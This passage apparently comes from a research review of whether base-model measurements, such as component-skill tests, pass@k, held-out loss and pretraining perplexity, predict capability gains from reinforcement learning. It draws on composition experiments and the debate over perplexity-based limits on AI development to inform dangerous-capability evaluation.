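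Kong and colleagues tested their theory on the string functions from the earlier experiment. RL on chains made the model as accurate on single functions as training on them directly did, and also enabled it to solve new chains. When they left a function out of the RL data, performance suffered, and only adding chains that used the function restored it, while practice on the function alone did not.

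Yuan and colleagues found some transfer to unpractised skills, since their model solved about 30% of three-function chains built from functions it had never chained during RL. But the result from Kong and colleagues suggests that a model is worse at chaining a skill it hasn't practised in chains, and that component training cannot make up the difference. A model might therefore learn to chain from harmless tasks and still be much less reliable with dangerous skills that it never practised in chains.

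The studies also disagree about how to prepare a model for RL. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* reports that, over three training runs, models averaged 49% on new relations after RL when SFT had taught the component skills separately, and 32% when SFT had used only composite questions. Kong and colleagues found that chains made better training data than isolated functions. They recommend SFT on chains that together include every skill, followed by RL on new combinations.

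The difference may come from what the model learns during SFT on combined tasks. A model that has memorised familiar sequences of relations may be unable to use their parts elsewhere, while varied chains can teach parts that the model can reuse. In both studies, RL on combined tasks helps a model that has those parts. This is a reason for evaluators to test the components directly, whatever kind of data the developer used.

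### More complicated structures than chains

In the string problems, the prompt specifies which functions to use and in what order, so the model only has to carry out the plan. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown because in that task the model must also find the plan. They object that earlier work, including the string experiment, treats combining skills as applying one after another and ignores that some component skills are harder than others.

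Park and colleagues distinguish solving longer problems from solving problems of a familiar length that have a new structure. They used RL to train models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts, the models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles, although this training included neither.

To test new structures, the researchers removed from training every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a four-number extension of it. The smallest model still learned to use these forms correctly. Before RL, it could write such expressions but very rarely used them for the right puzzles, even with 512 times the sampling budget used in training. In this case, RL taught the model when to use a combination it could already write.

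Some structures remained harder than others. An arithmetic expression is a tree in which each operation joins two smaller parts. The easiest four-number expressions have two numbers on each side of the final operation. The hardest have one number on the left and a calculation with the other three on the right, as in 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) = 24. To write this from left to right, a model has to commit to dividing 6 before it has written the calculation that makes the division useful.

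For expressions whose main operation was division, the smallest model was correct 88% of the time when the work was split evenly between the two sides. Its accuracy was 77% when the longer calculation was on the left and 61% when it was on the right. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%. Models trained by SFT learned the structures in a different order, so the difficulty seems to come partly from RL, not just the arithmetic.

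Dangerous tasks may also require early choices whose value becomes clear only much later. A model that can follow a given sequence of steps might still fail to choose that sequence itself. A harmless task used to test whether a model can chain its skills should therefore require planning similar to that of the dangerous task, as well as a similar number of steps.

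## Is mastery of every component skill enough?

Mastery of every component skill is not enough. RL usually also requires the model to complete the task, or an easier version of it, at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce.

### When a group of answers teaches nothing

GRPO, a widely used form of RL with a checker, compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers in its group of G. Answer i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is

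Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

If one of 16 answers is correct, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one has about −0.26. A single success therefore has a strong influence. But if all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hardest problems, which a model could learn the most from, are also the most likely to produce groups with no correct answer.

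If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G.

If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.001 and makes G = 16 attempts per prompt, the chance of at least one success on a prompt is about 1.6%, so only about 32 of 2,000 prompts would give the model anything to learn from. With p = 0.00001, a single pass through 2,000 prompts would probably produce no successes.

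Groups in which every answer is correct also have zero advantages, so only groups with both correct and wrong answers are informative. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of an informative group as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that an answer is correct and G is the number of answers in the group. This chance is highest when p is one half. Uninformative groups are common in practice. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while a 9-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics, and 69% were either all correct or all wrong.

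The same paper proposes a different rule, which gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1 regardless of how the rest of the group did. Under this rule, a group of wrong answers does change the model, by making those answers less likely. That may stop the model from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't show which of the many other possible answers is right.

Component scores don't determine how often a model will complete the whole task during RL. Two models might each perform all five steps of a task perfectly, but one makes each of the four transitions between steps with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.1. The first completes the task in about 6% of attempts, so about 64% of its groups of 16 attempts contain a success. The second completes it once in 10,000 attempts on average, so only about 0.16% of its groups contain one.

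### Combining the two measurements

Qu's *Primitives and Paths* proposes to predict the effect of RL from two properties of the model before RL: full-solution support (success on the whole task) and component coverage (success on the separate steps). High and low values of each give four combinations:

| Component coverage | Full-solution support | Qu's name | Expected effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
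| High | High | Amplification | Pass@1 rises a lot, and pass@k at large k rises little |
| High | Low | Composition-limited | Both rise if RL finds some successes; otherwise neither does |
| Low | Low | Acquisition-limited | Little gain until other training supplies the missing skills |
| Low | High | Diagnostic mismatch | None predicted, because the component tests are probably wrong |

The composition-limited case motivates component tests, but Qu does not predict that RL will succeed in it. If the model never succeeds during RL, a developer would have to add something, such as worked examples of the whole task, easier problems or rewards for intermediate steps.

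Qu presents these as regions without sharp boundaries. Whether a success rate counts as low depends on the sampling budget, as does Li and Liu's accessible support. A rate of one in 100,000 may be too low for a small RL run but enough for a very large one.

### Measuring a model before RL

To apply the method, an evaluator first needs correct solutions from a source other than the RL-trained model, such as human experts, a stronger model or a program. The evaluator then divides each solution into an ordered list of steps.

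The evaluator measures full-solution support by sampling as many answers as the budget allows, computing pass@k, and reading some of the successful answers to check that the reasoning is valid. To measure component coverage, the evaluator gives the model the correct intermediate result at each step and names the next operation. Coverage is the model's success rate on its weakest step.

Qu uses the weakest step's score because one missing skill can block the whole task. A model that always succeeds at nine steps and succeeds at the tenth 5% of the time has an average of 90.5%, but it would complete the chain only about 5% of the time. However, chance errors in testing tend to push the minimum too low. If a model's true success rate is 90% on each of ten steps and the evaluator tests each step 20 times, the lowest score will typically be about 80%. The minimum also doesn't account for the number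 of steps. Two steps at 90% and ten steps at 90% have the same coverage, although the product rule predicts success rates of 81% and 35%. Qu recommends reporting the average alongside the minimum.

Another measurement, the handoff curve, shows where a model gets stuck. The evaluator gives it the first t steps of a correct solution and records H(t), the probability that it completes the rest. The composition gap is

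H(t) − H(0),

or how much this help improves on the model's unaided success rate. Qu treats a large gap as consistent with difficulty in joining steps.

A gap can also appear when joining the steps adds no difficulty. If a model performs each of five steps at 90% and never fails at a transition between them, its success rate is 59% unaided and 90% with the first four steps supplied, because only one step remains. An evaluator should therefore compare H(t) with the product of the success rates on the remaining steps. Varying the help can narrow down the cause further. If the model continues correctly only when the evaluator also names the next operation, it can carry out the step but has trouble choosing it.

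Qu asks evaluators to make all these measurements and set the thresholds for high and low before they see the RL results. Otherwise they could move the thresholds to fit the outcome. Qu does not yet have a principled way to choose the thresholds.

### Models that knew both operations

Qu tested the two main measurements on a simplified version of the string-function task that Yuan and colleagues used. One operation rotates a five-digit string to the left, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each problem chains two to four operations and uses both kinds, and an answer counts only if every intermediate string is correct.

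The experiment used three small models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Qu gave copies of each model different supervised training. Some copies learned only to rotate, while others learned both operations separately. Qu then trained some of each kind on 100 or 300 examples of mixed chains. Before RL, Qu sampled 64 answers to each of 150 held-out problems. Every copy then went through the same RL procedure, with 150 updates and three separate runs.

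The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct on these problems before and after RL, averaged over the three runs.

| Supervised training | Accuracy on rotation alone | Accuracy on addition alone | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 100% | 0% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 100 chains | 99–100% | 0% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 chains | 95–100% | 0–1% | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
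| Both operations | 100% | 100% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 chains | 100% | 100% | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, then 300 chains | 100% | 100% | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

All three models that had learned both operations separately performed them almost perfectly. None solved any held-out chains before RL, and the two Qwen models still solved none afterwards. Near-perfect component scores did not ensure that RL would teach even these very short chains.

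One hundred examples of chains changed the result for all three models. They raised Gemma's success rate from zero to 54.8% even before RL, and gave the two Qwen models enough successes for RL to reinforce. But only 22 sequences of two to four steps use both operations, so 100 examples could show most of them several times. A real dangerous task has far more possible sequences, so a similar number of examples might help much less.

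### Six prompts in 2,000

Gemma's improvement from zero to 47.6% seems compatible with the claim that RL needs successes to reinforce, because the model had occasionally solved the RL problems before RL. Qu found in the training logs that, with 64 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, it had solved six prompts at least once. The test on held-out problems had not detected this ability in 9,600 answers.

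That miss was more likely than not. If the model solved each of the six prompts once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, 9,600 answers would contain no success about 64% of the time. An evaluator would need about 64,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

An end-to-end score of zero can therefore precede a large gain from RL, even when the evaluator samples thousands of answers. When successes are this rare, luck may also affect whether a run learns anything, because the first few reinforced successes make later ones more likely. After RL, Gemma's pass@64 was 50.0%, barely above its pass@1. The averages do not show whether Gemma had learned to solve about half the problems reliably and the rest almost never, or whether some of the three runs succeeded much more than others.

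### A skill that appeared only inside chains

Component tests also underestimated some models. Models that had learned rotation and then been trained on 300 mixed chains almost always failed at the addition alone. Yet they sometimes did it correctly within a chain, and RL raised their success on whole chains to 17–40%. An evaluator who relied on the weakest component score would have concluded that they lacked a necessary skill.

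These models had practised single-operation prompts only with rotation, so they may have learned to rotate whenever a prompt asked for one operation. To check for such cases, Qu's protocol has the evaluator read the successful answers to see whether they use different steps from the expected ones, use the expected steps despite failing the component tests, or reach the right answer by invalid reasoning. This check works only if the evaluator finds some successes. After this training but before RL, Gemma solved just 2% of the problems in 64 attempts, so a smaller test might have found none.

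### What component scores added

Qu concedes that the experiment does not establish that component coverage improves predictions once full-solution support is known. Across the table's 18 combinations of model and supervised training, a rule that predicts a gain from RL whenever the model solved any held-out problem beforehand is right in 17 and wrong only for Gemma. A rule that predicts a gain whenever both component scores are high is right in 13.

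Component tests can predict more than end-to-end tests when a model has more supervised training to come. Before they saw any chains, the models that knew one operation and those that knew both all scored zero end to end. After training on 100 examples of chains and the same RL, the models that had known only rotation still scored zero, while those that had known both scored between 31% and 98%. Only the component scores distinguished these two groups in advance. An evaluator who tests a base model before any post-training is in the same position, because later SFT may include examples of the relevant chains.

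This is stronger support for component tests than the results of RL alone, although it comes from three small models and two easy operations. It also shows that the answer can depend on when the evaluator tests the model. Once a model has seen examples of chains, its successes on whole chains already reflect much of what the component scores would have predicted.

### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

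Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied how difficult the RL problems should be. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. A typical problem described the numbers of animals in several places and asked the model to calculate one of those numbers. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations.

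With 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all problems in this range, some of those with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none of those with 15 to 20. An answer counted only if every step was correct, which largely rules out lucky guesses. The researchers then trained copies of the model with RL on problems of different lengths.

RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, at the edge of the model's ability, improved pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, both on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations soon stopped making progress, although these used the same kinds of arithmetic the model had already learned. RL on problems with 7 to 10 operations also made little progress. On the lengths covered by pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128.

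These results support Yuan and colleagues' suspicion that some studies found RL improved only reliability because those studies mostly used problems the base model could already solve. On somewhat longer problems, the model succeeds often enough to learn and still has room to improve. If RL training contains only problems far beyond the model's ability, mastering the component skills does not help, because the model almost never reaches a correct answer.

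The amount of pretraining on harder problems had a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of longer problems in the pretraining data, RL added most when that share was about 20%, improving pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With a larger share, the base model started out better and RL added less. In Qu's experiment, the largest gain also came from a model with a moderate initial score, which rose from 19.2% to 86.8%. A model with a higher component or end-to-end score can therefore gain less from RL, even if it is the better model after training.

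### Component skills in a rarely seen setting

A dangerous domain may resemble a setting that rarely appears in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested such a case with the same kinds of arithmetic problem written about either zoos or schools. Pretraining included zoo problems of every length but only two-operation school problems. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems with 2 to 20 operations.

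RL failed to teach the model to solve longer school problems when school problems made up at most 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1% it succeeded even on those with 20 operations. A little practice with the basic skills in a new setting was therefore enough for RL to build on, given that the model had practised longer chains elsewhere. This supports the idea that component skills can be an early sign of later abilities.

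But when the model had seen only short school problems in pretraining, the RL data also had to include school problems. RL on zoo problems alone did little for longer school problems, and making 1% of the RL data school problems made little difference. With 10%, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points. In another experiment, RL on zoo problems alone transferred well to school problems when school problems of every length made up just 0.1% of the pretraining data.

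These results suggest more limited transfer than the experiment in which RL on strings improved performance on Countdown. If dangerous domains worked like the school problems, harmless RL might add little dangerous capability to a model that had only the separate skills in those domains, but it could add much more to one that had read even a few complete examples. Very small models trained on two kinds of story may transfer skills less readily than large language models do, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how much dangerous data would matter in practice.

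### How easier problems make harder ones reachable

A model that never completes a hard task can still learn it if RL includes easier versions. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a puzzle in which several paths spread out from a central point and the model had to find the one leading to a given end point. The model never solved the version with ten paths of ten points each. Its success rate stayed at zero after ordinary RL on this version, and also after training with three methods meant to encourage varied attempts or give credit for useful intermediate steps.

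Two of those methods judge a step by whether it makes later success more likely, so they also have nothing to measure if no continuation succeeds. The researchers also tried using stronger models to judge the steps. This produced some signal but did not improve performance, and the model's answers often degenerated into repetition.

The researchers got the model to learn the hard puzzles without changing the RL method, by mixing in an equal number of puzzles with five paths of five points. Much easier puzzles did not help. With two paths of five points, the model learned to explore only two paths and then answer. With five paths of two points, it could look up the answer and never learned to go back and try another path. Mixing all the versions together also worked, so a developer does not need to know in advance which difficulty is right.

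A copy of the model whose RL used only puzzles with five paths of five points solved about 65% of the hard puzzles. An evaluation before RL would have found no success on the hard puzzles, and leaving them out of the RL data did not prevent the improvement.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for this kind of progress. They analyse a very simple network that can already perform any single step perfectly and has to learn only which step comes next. They prove that RL can teach it short chains of steps. But if the network starts with no information about the order, the training signal from chains well beyond a critical length shrinks exponentially with length. Supervised training that gives the correct intermediate result at every step does not have this problem.

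When the training data contain chains of gradually increasing length, the network learns the shorter chains first and then the longer ones. As it masters one length, it begins to succeed at the next, and those successes provide the training signal for that length. If the gap between lengths is too large, performance on the longer chains stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to near perfection. Experiments with multiplication of increasingly long numbers showed similar behaviour.

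As in the string experiment, shorter chains would give an evaluator earlier warning than the longest ones. The mathematical analysis covers a one-layer network that initially encodes nothing about order. A pretrained language model usually encodes some information about order already, so its plateaus may be shorter or absent.

### Worked examples and hints

Developers can also give a model successful solutions to problems it rarely or never solves. Cai and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to solve them, up to 256. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems the model could barely solve and ten it could not quite solve, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to them. They then trained it with RL on problems chosen to suit its ability.

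Across five models, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, using only about 60 worked solutions per model, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the method also changed which problems RL used, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the solutions. It does show that 256 failed attempts before training are only weak evidence that a developer could not later get the model to succeed with modest help.

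Hints are another option. Xia and colleagues trained one model to write hints whenever another failed every attempt at a problem. A hint that gives away a crucial step may produce correct answers without teaching the model to find them unaided. Their mathematics relates success with and without a hint:

p ≥ pₕ · e^(−ρ)

where p is the success rate without the hint, pₕ is the success rate with it, and ρ measures how much more likely the hint makes the correct answers. If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 2, it must already succeed at least 6.8% of the time without one. Large values of ρ give almost no guarantee. An evaluator could use hints in the same way, to find out whether a model that appears to have no successes is close to having some.

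### When successes reward the wrong steps

Even frequent successes do not guarantee that RL will teach a model to join its skills correctly. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified model that has every component skill and must learn which to use at each step. They show that RL makes a choice more likely only if their task-advantage ratio,

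P(success if the model makes the choice) / P(success if it does not),

is greater than 1. The correct choice can fail this condition when wrong steps also lead to accepted answers.

In the paper's smallest example, the prompt is the number 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. The checker always accepts "1, 1" but accepts "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1, so the best policy is always to write "1, 1". Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. It succeeds with probability p if its first digit is 1, and with probability (1 − p)/2 if its first digit is 2. Writing 1 first is therefore more likely to succeed only when p is greater than one third.

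A model that starts with p = 0.3 has a 30% chance of success after writing 1 and a 35% chance after writing 2. RL therefore pushes it towards "2, 2", which succeeds half the time. The model can write both digits and earns rewards from the start, but it learns the wrong combination.

A model can also have a high pass rate without getting a useful signal from RL. For example, it might see a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and have to multiply together a particular subset without being told which. The model includes or skips each number, and both operations are trivial. Any wrong subset gives the correct answer half the time. A correct choice about one number helps only if every other choice is also correct, so its initial advantage is just 1 in 2^(d−1), or about one in 524,000 for 20 numbers. The model would score about 50% before RL, with pass@k close to 100%, but RL would take impractically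 long to find the right subset.

Barzilai and colleagues expect ordinary reasoning problems to be easier, because a wrong step usually makes a correct final answer less likely. If a wrong choice at any step halves the chance of success, the amount of RL needed grows only with the square of the chain's length. It therefore matters to an evaluator how the checker in later training would score partly wrong solutions. A model with every component skill is more likely to learn a dangerous chain if rewards reliably distinguish good steps from bad ones than if it can often earn them by accident.

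## Which measurements of a base model predict the gain from reinforcement learning?

The best-supported predictor is how often a base model succeeds when given many attempts at the task or closely related ones. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI has proposed as a basis for limits on AI development, tracks general ability but has failed to predict large gains from reinforcement learning.

A measurement can predict how well a model will do after RL without predicting how much RL will improve it. Suppose two base models score 20% and 60% on a test, and RL adds 10 percentage points to each. The base scores perfectly predict the final scores but contain no information about the gain. An evaluator cares mostly about the final score, since that determines how dangerous the model is. For a task that base models almost never complete, the final score and the gain are nearly equal, and a good predictor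 has to distinguish between models that all start near zero.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a passage, you look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

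L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss L is their average, 1.07. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e^L, here about 2.9, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss measurements going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Under these standards, developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A Chinese news report on the debate, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the reasons for choosing loss: it summarizes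 many abilities in one number, it does not reach a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do, and it could give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR also noted that scores on a general index of capabilities had not sped up as much. A given fall in loss therefore does not always bring the same gain in ability.

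One reason is that much of the earlier progress didn't come from pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

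Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on RL, so a limit based on it would ignore whatever RL adds. His main evidence compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report:

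| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

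Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe how the index combines many benchmarks into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They give each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve relates a model's score on a benchmark to how far its capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. They fitted this to data from about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. They acknowledge that one number oversimplifies a model's abilities and that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. A gap of 22 points shows a large difference in general performance, but it doesn't show which abilities RL improved.

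The comparison also shows a limit of every measurement in this section. If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had much the same base model, they differed only in the amount and kind of post-training they received, and no test of that base model could have predicted which would score highest. A test before RL can at best predict the result of a particular training plan, so an evaluator needs to know the plan or assume an ambitious one.

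Faisal reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Developers deciding how tightly to guard a model need an upper bound to know whether they can rule out a dangerous ability.

Loss is even less informative about a particular dangerous task than about general ability, because it averages over all the test text. Suppose 0.1% of that text concerns a dangerous subject, and a new model lowers the loss on this part from 1.5 to 1.0, a big improvement. That lowers the overall loss by only 0.0005, a quarter of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its figures could miss an improvement in biology entirely. An evaluator could instead measure loss on text about the dangerous subject, but that loss would still include many tokens that have nothing to do with carrying out the task.

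Losses are also hard to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz notes, different tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) and different test data give different losses. A developer who wanted to avoid a limit could also make the loss look worse without weakening the final model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. They expect auditors to notice anything so obvious, and they worry more about subtler methods. According to 机器之心, Kaplan objects that such manipulation would cost almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss.

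Westover and two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Lifland, still favour limits on loss as one part of a larger system, because slowing pretraining would delay some progress even if RL continued. They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a base model could stay within a limit on loss and still gain very dangerous abilities from RL.

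### Scores after supervised fine-tuning

Choosing the version of a model that scores highest after SFT does not always give the best model after RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found many exceptions in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They put hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters through SFT and RL and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In some cases, SFT raised a model's score, but after RL the model did substantially worse than the base model did with RL alone.

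SFT can raise a model's score in ways that limit what RL can add. Kang and colleagues found that high scores can reflect training on easier or more uniform examples. For instance, models trained only on short solutions could score higher immediately after SFT than models trained on solutions of varied length, but they often scored lower after RL. A model that has learned one brief way to solve each problem answers easy problems correctly more often, but it produces fewer alternatives for RL to reinforce when that way fails.

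Kang and colleagues found two better predictors, pass@k at large k and the model's loss on worked solutions it had not seen in training. These measurements raised R², the share of the variation in results that a prediction explains, by as much as 0.5 compared with predicting directly from scores before RL.

The success of held-out loss is compatible with Kaplan's criticism of pretraining loss. Pretraining loss is measured on general text, while Kang and colleagues used text that resembled what the model would have to produce during RL. They also compared models that went through similar RL, whereas OpenAI's models went through very different amounts of it.

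An evaluator could copy this method by having experts write solutions to a dangerous task, keeping the solutions out of the training data, and measuring the model's loss on them. The evidence for this method comes only from mathematics. The models tested had also already been through SFT, so the evidence does not show how well loss on worked solutions would predict the gain for a base model.

### Pass@k before reinforcement learning

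*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tests pass@k on base models themselves. The researchers pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies of it along the way, and applied RL to these copies. They put eight solved examples in each prompt when they tested the base models.

The copy trained on only 4 billion tokens answered about 2% of school mathematics problems correctly in one attempt. RL raised this to about 18%. Copies with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards, on both school and competition problems. The researchers suggest using pass@k as a low-compute check on whether RL will help.

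This relationship is between the scores before and after RL, so it would hold perfectly even if RL added nothing. Their other experiments give more information about the gain. They pretrained a larger model (4 billion parameters) on the same text. It did better than the small model both before and after RL but did not gain more. They also pretrained the small model again with an extra 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, and its gain from RL on competition problems became substantially larger.

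Greater capability before RL therefore came with a larger gain in only one of the two cases. The gain depended on whether the model had read more text relevant to the task. Likewise, in the earlier experiment with problems about zoos and schools, a small amount of relevant pretraining determined whether RL could teach a model to solve longer problems. An evaluator might learn something from how much material on a dangerous subject a developer left in the pretraining data, as well as from the model's scores.

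The results of RL also depended on chance. For some copies that had seen between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL improved the model in some runs but not in others that differed only in their random starting conditions. The main results exclude the failed runs, so they are a better guide to what RL could achieve from each copy than to what a single run would achieve. That makes them more useful to an evaluator worried about the worst case, but it also makes the link between pass@k and later results look tighter than it would be for a developer who trains once.

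Training between the base model and RL also changed the outcome. RL applied directly to a copy of the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the researchers first fine-tuned the same copy on one worked solution per problem, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning, not RL itself, narrows what a model can solve.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results of Yue and colleagues, who found that base models overtook RL models when both were allowed many attempts per problem, even with no separate SFT stage between them. One possible reason is that many base models' pretraining data now includes worked solutions. The number of attempts could also matter, because the base models overtook the RL models at tens or hundreds of attempts, and a test that stops at 32 could miss this.

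The variety of solutions in the SFT data also had a large effect. The data contained an average of about 23 correct solutions per problem. SFT on all of them gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL alone, but SFT on only one solution per problem did not. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that uniform examples can produce misleading scores. A base model's pass@k therefore predicts the result of RL better when the evaluator knows what SFT the developer plans to do first.

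### When success on the exact task doesn't matter

A base model's performance on a task can also be almost irrelevant to the result of RL. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, found such a case in SD3.5-M, a model that generates images from text. They compared it with a version that other researchers had trained by RL, generating 32 images with each model for each of 553 prompts that were not in the RL data. A program checked whether each image contained exactly the right objects, in the right colours and positions.

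The prompts tested six skills. For four of them, such as counting objects or drawing two objects together, the base model could already solve nearly every prompt within 32 attempts, and RL mostly made its successes more frequent. One image from the RL model was worth 4 to 10 from the base model. But for spatial relations, as in "a cup left of an umbrella", the base model got 16% of the images right and solved 69% of the prompts at least once. After RL, it got 94% of the images right and solved every prompt.

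Of the 100 prompts about spatial relations, 31 had produced no success in 32 attempts. The RL model solved these 93% of the time, about as often as the prompts that the base model could already solve:

| Successes in 32 images before RL | Success rate after RL: spatial relations | Success rate after RL: other five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% |
| 1–2 | 91% | 44% |
| 3–8 | 97% | 82% |
| 9–16 | 95% | 93% |

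A prompt's success rate before RL was a good predictor of its success rate afterwards for the other skills, but did not predict it at all for spatial relations.

Zhang and Liu attribute the failures on prompts about spatial relations to a shared weakness. The base model usually drew objects without giving enough weight to words like "left" and "above". It succeeded occasionally on some of these prompts, and RL rewarded those successes. Because the same network handles every prompt, the correction carried over to prompts on which the model had never succeeded. They argue that this requires a weakness shared by many prompts, successes on some of them, and enough of those prompts in the RL data. Spatial relations met all three conditions and made up 41% of the training samples.

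Other failures had a separate cause. When asked for a purple bear, the base model always drew a purple toy, which the checking program classified as a teddy bear. What the model learned from other prompts didn't correct this, and it still failed after RL. A version trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the base model did learn to draw the bear that the program expected.

For dangerous tasks, an evaluator should therefore measure pass@k on a family of similar tasks as well as on the exact task of concern. A model that has never completed one chain of steps may still complete others that need the same kind of planning. If the first chain fails for a reason that the others share, RL on the others could make it succeed. The average success rate of 16% on spatial relations suggested that RL could improve performance on all 100 prompts, including the 31 without a success.

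The same point applies to component tests. Zhang and Liu generated 128 images with the base model for each of the 31 prompts. The model included both objects in 28% of the images and arranged them correctly in only 5% of those. An evaluator who tested only these prompts would have recorded a very weak component skill and expected little from RL. Across all spatial-relation prompts, the base model arranged the objects correctly in 39% of the images that included both.

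These larger samples also show that the base model could sometimes succeed on the 31 prompts. It drew both objects in the requested arrangement in 56 of about 4,000 images, or 1.4%. Zhang and Liu note that 32 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 9%. Their comparison shows that the exact success rate, somewhere between zero and a half, made no difference to the result.

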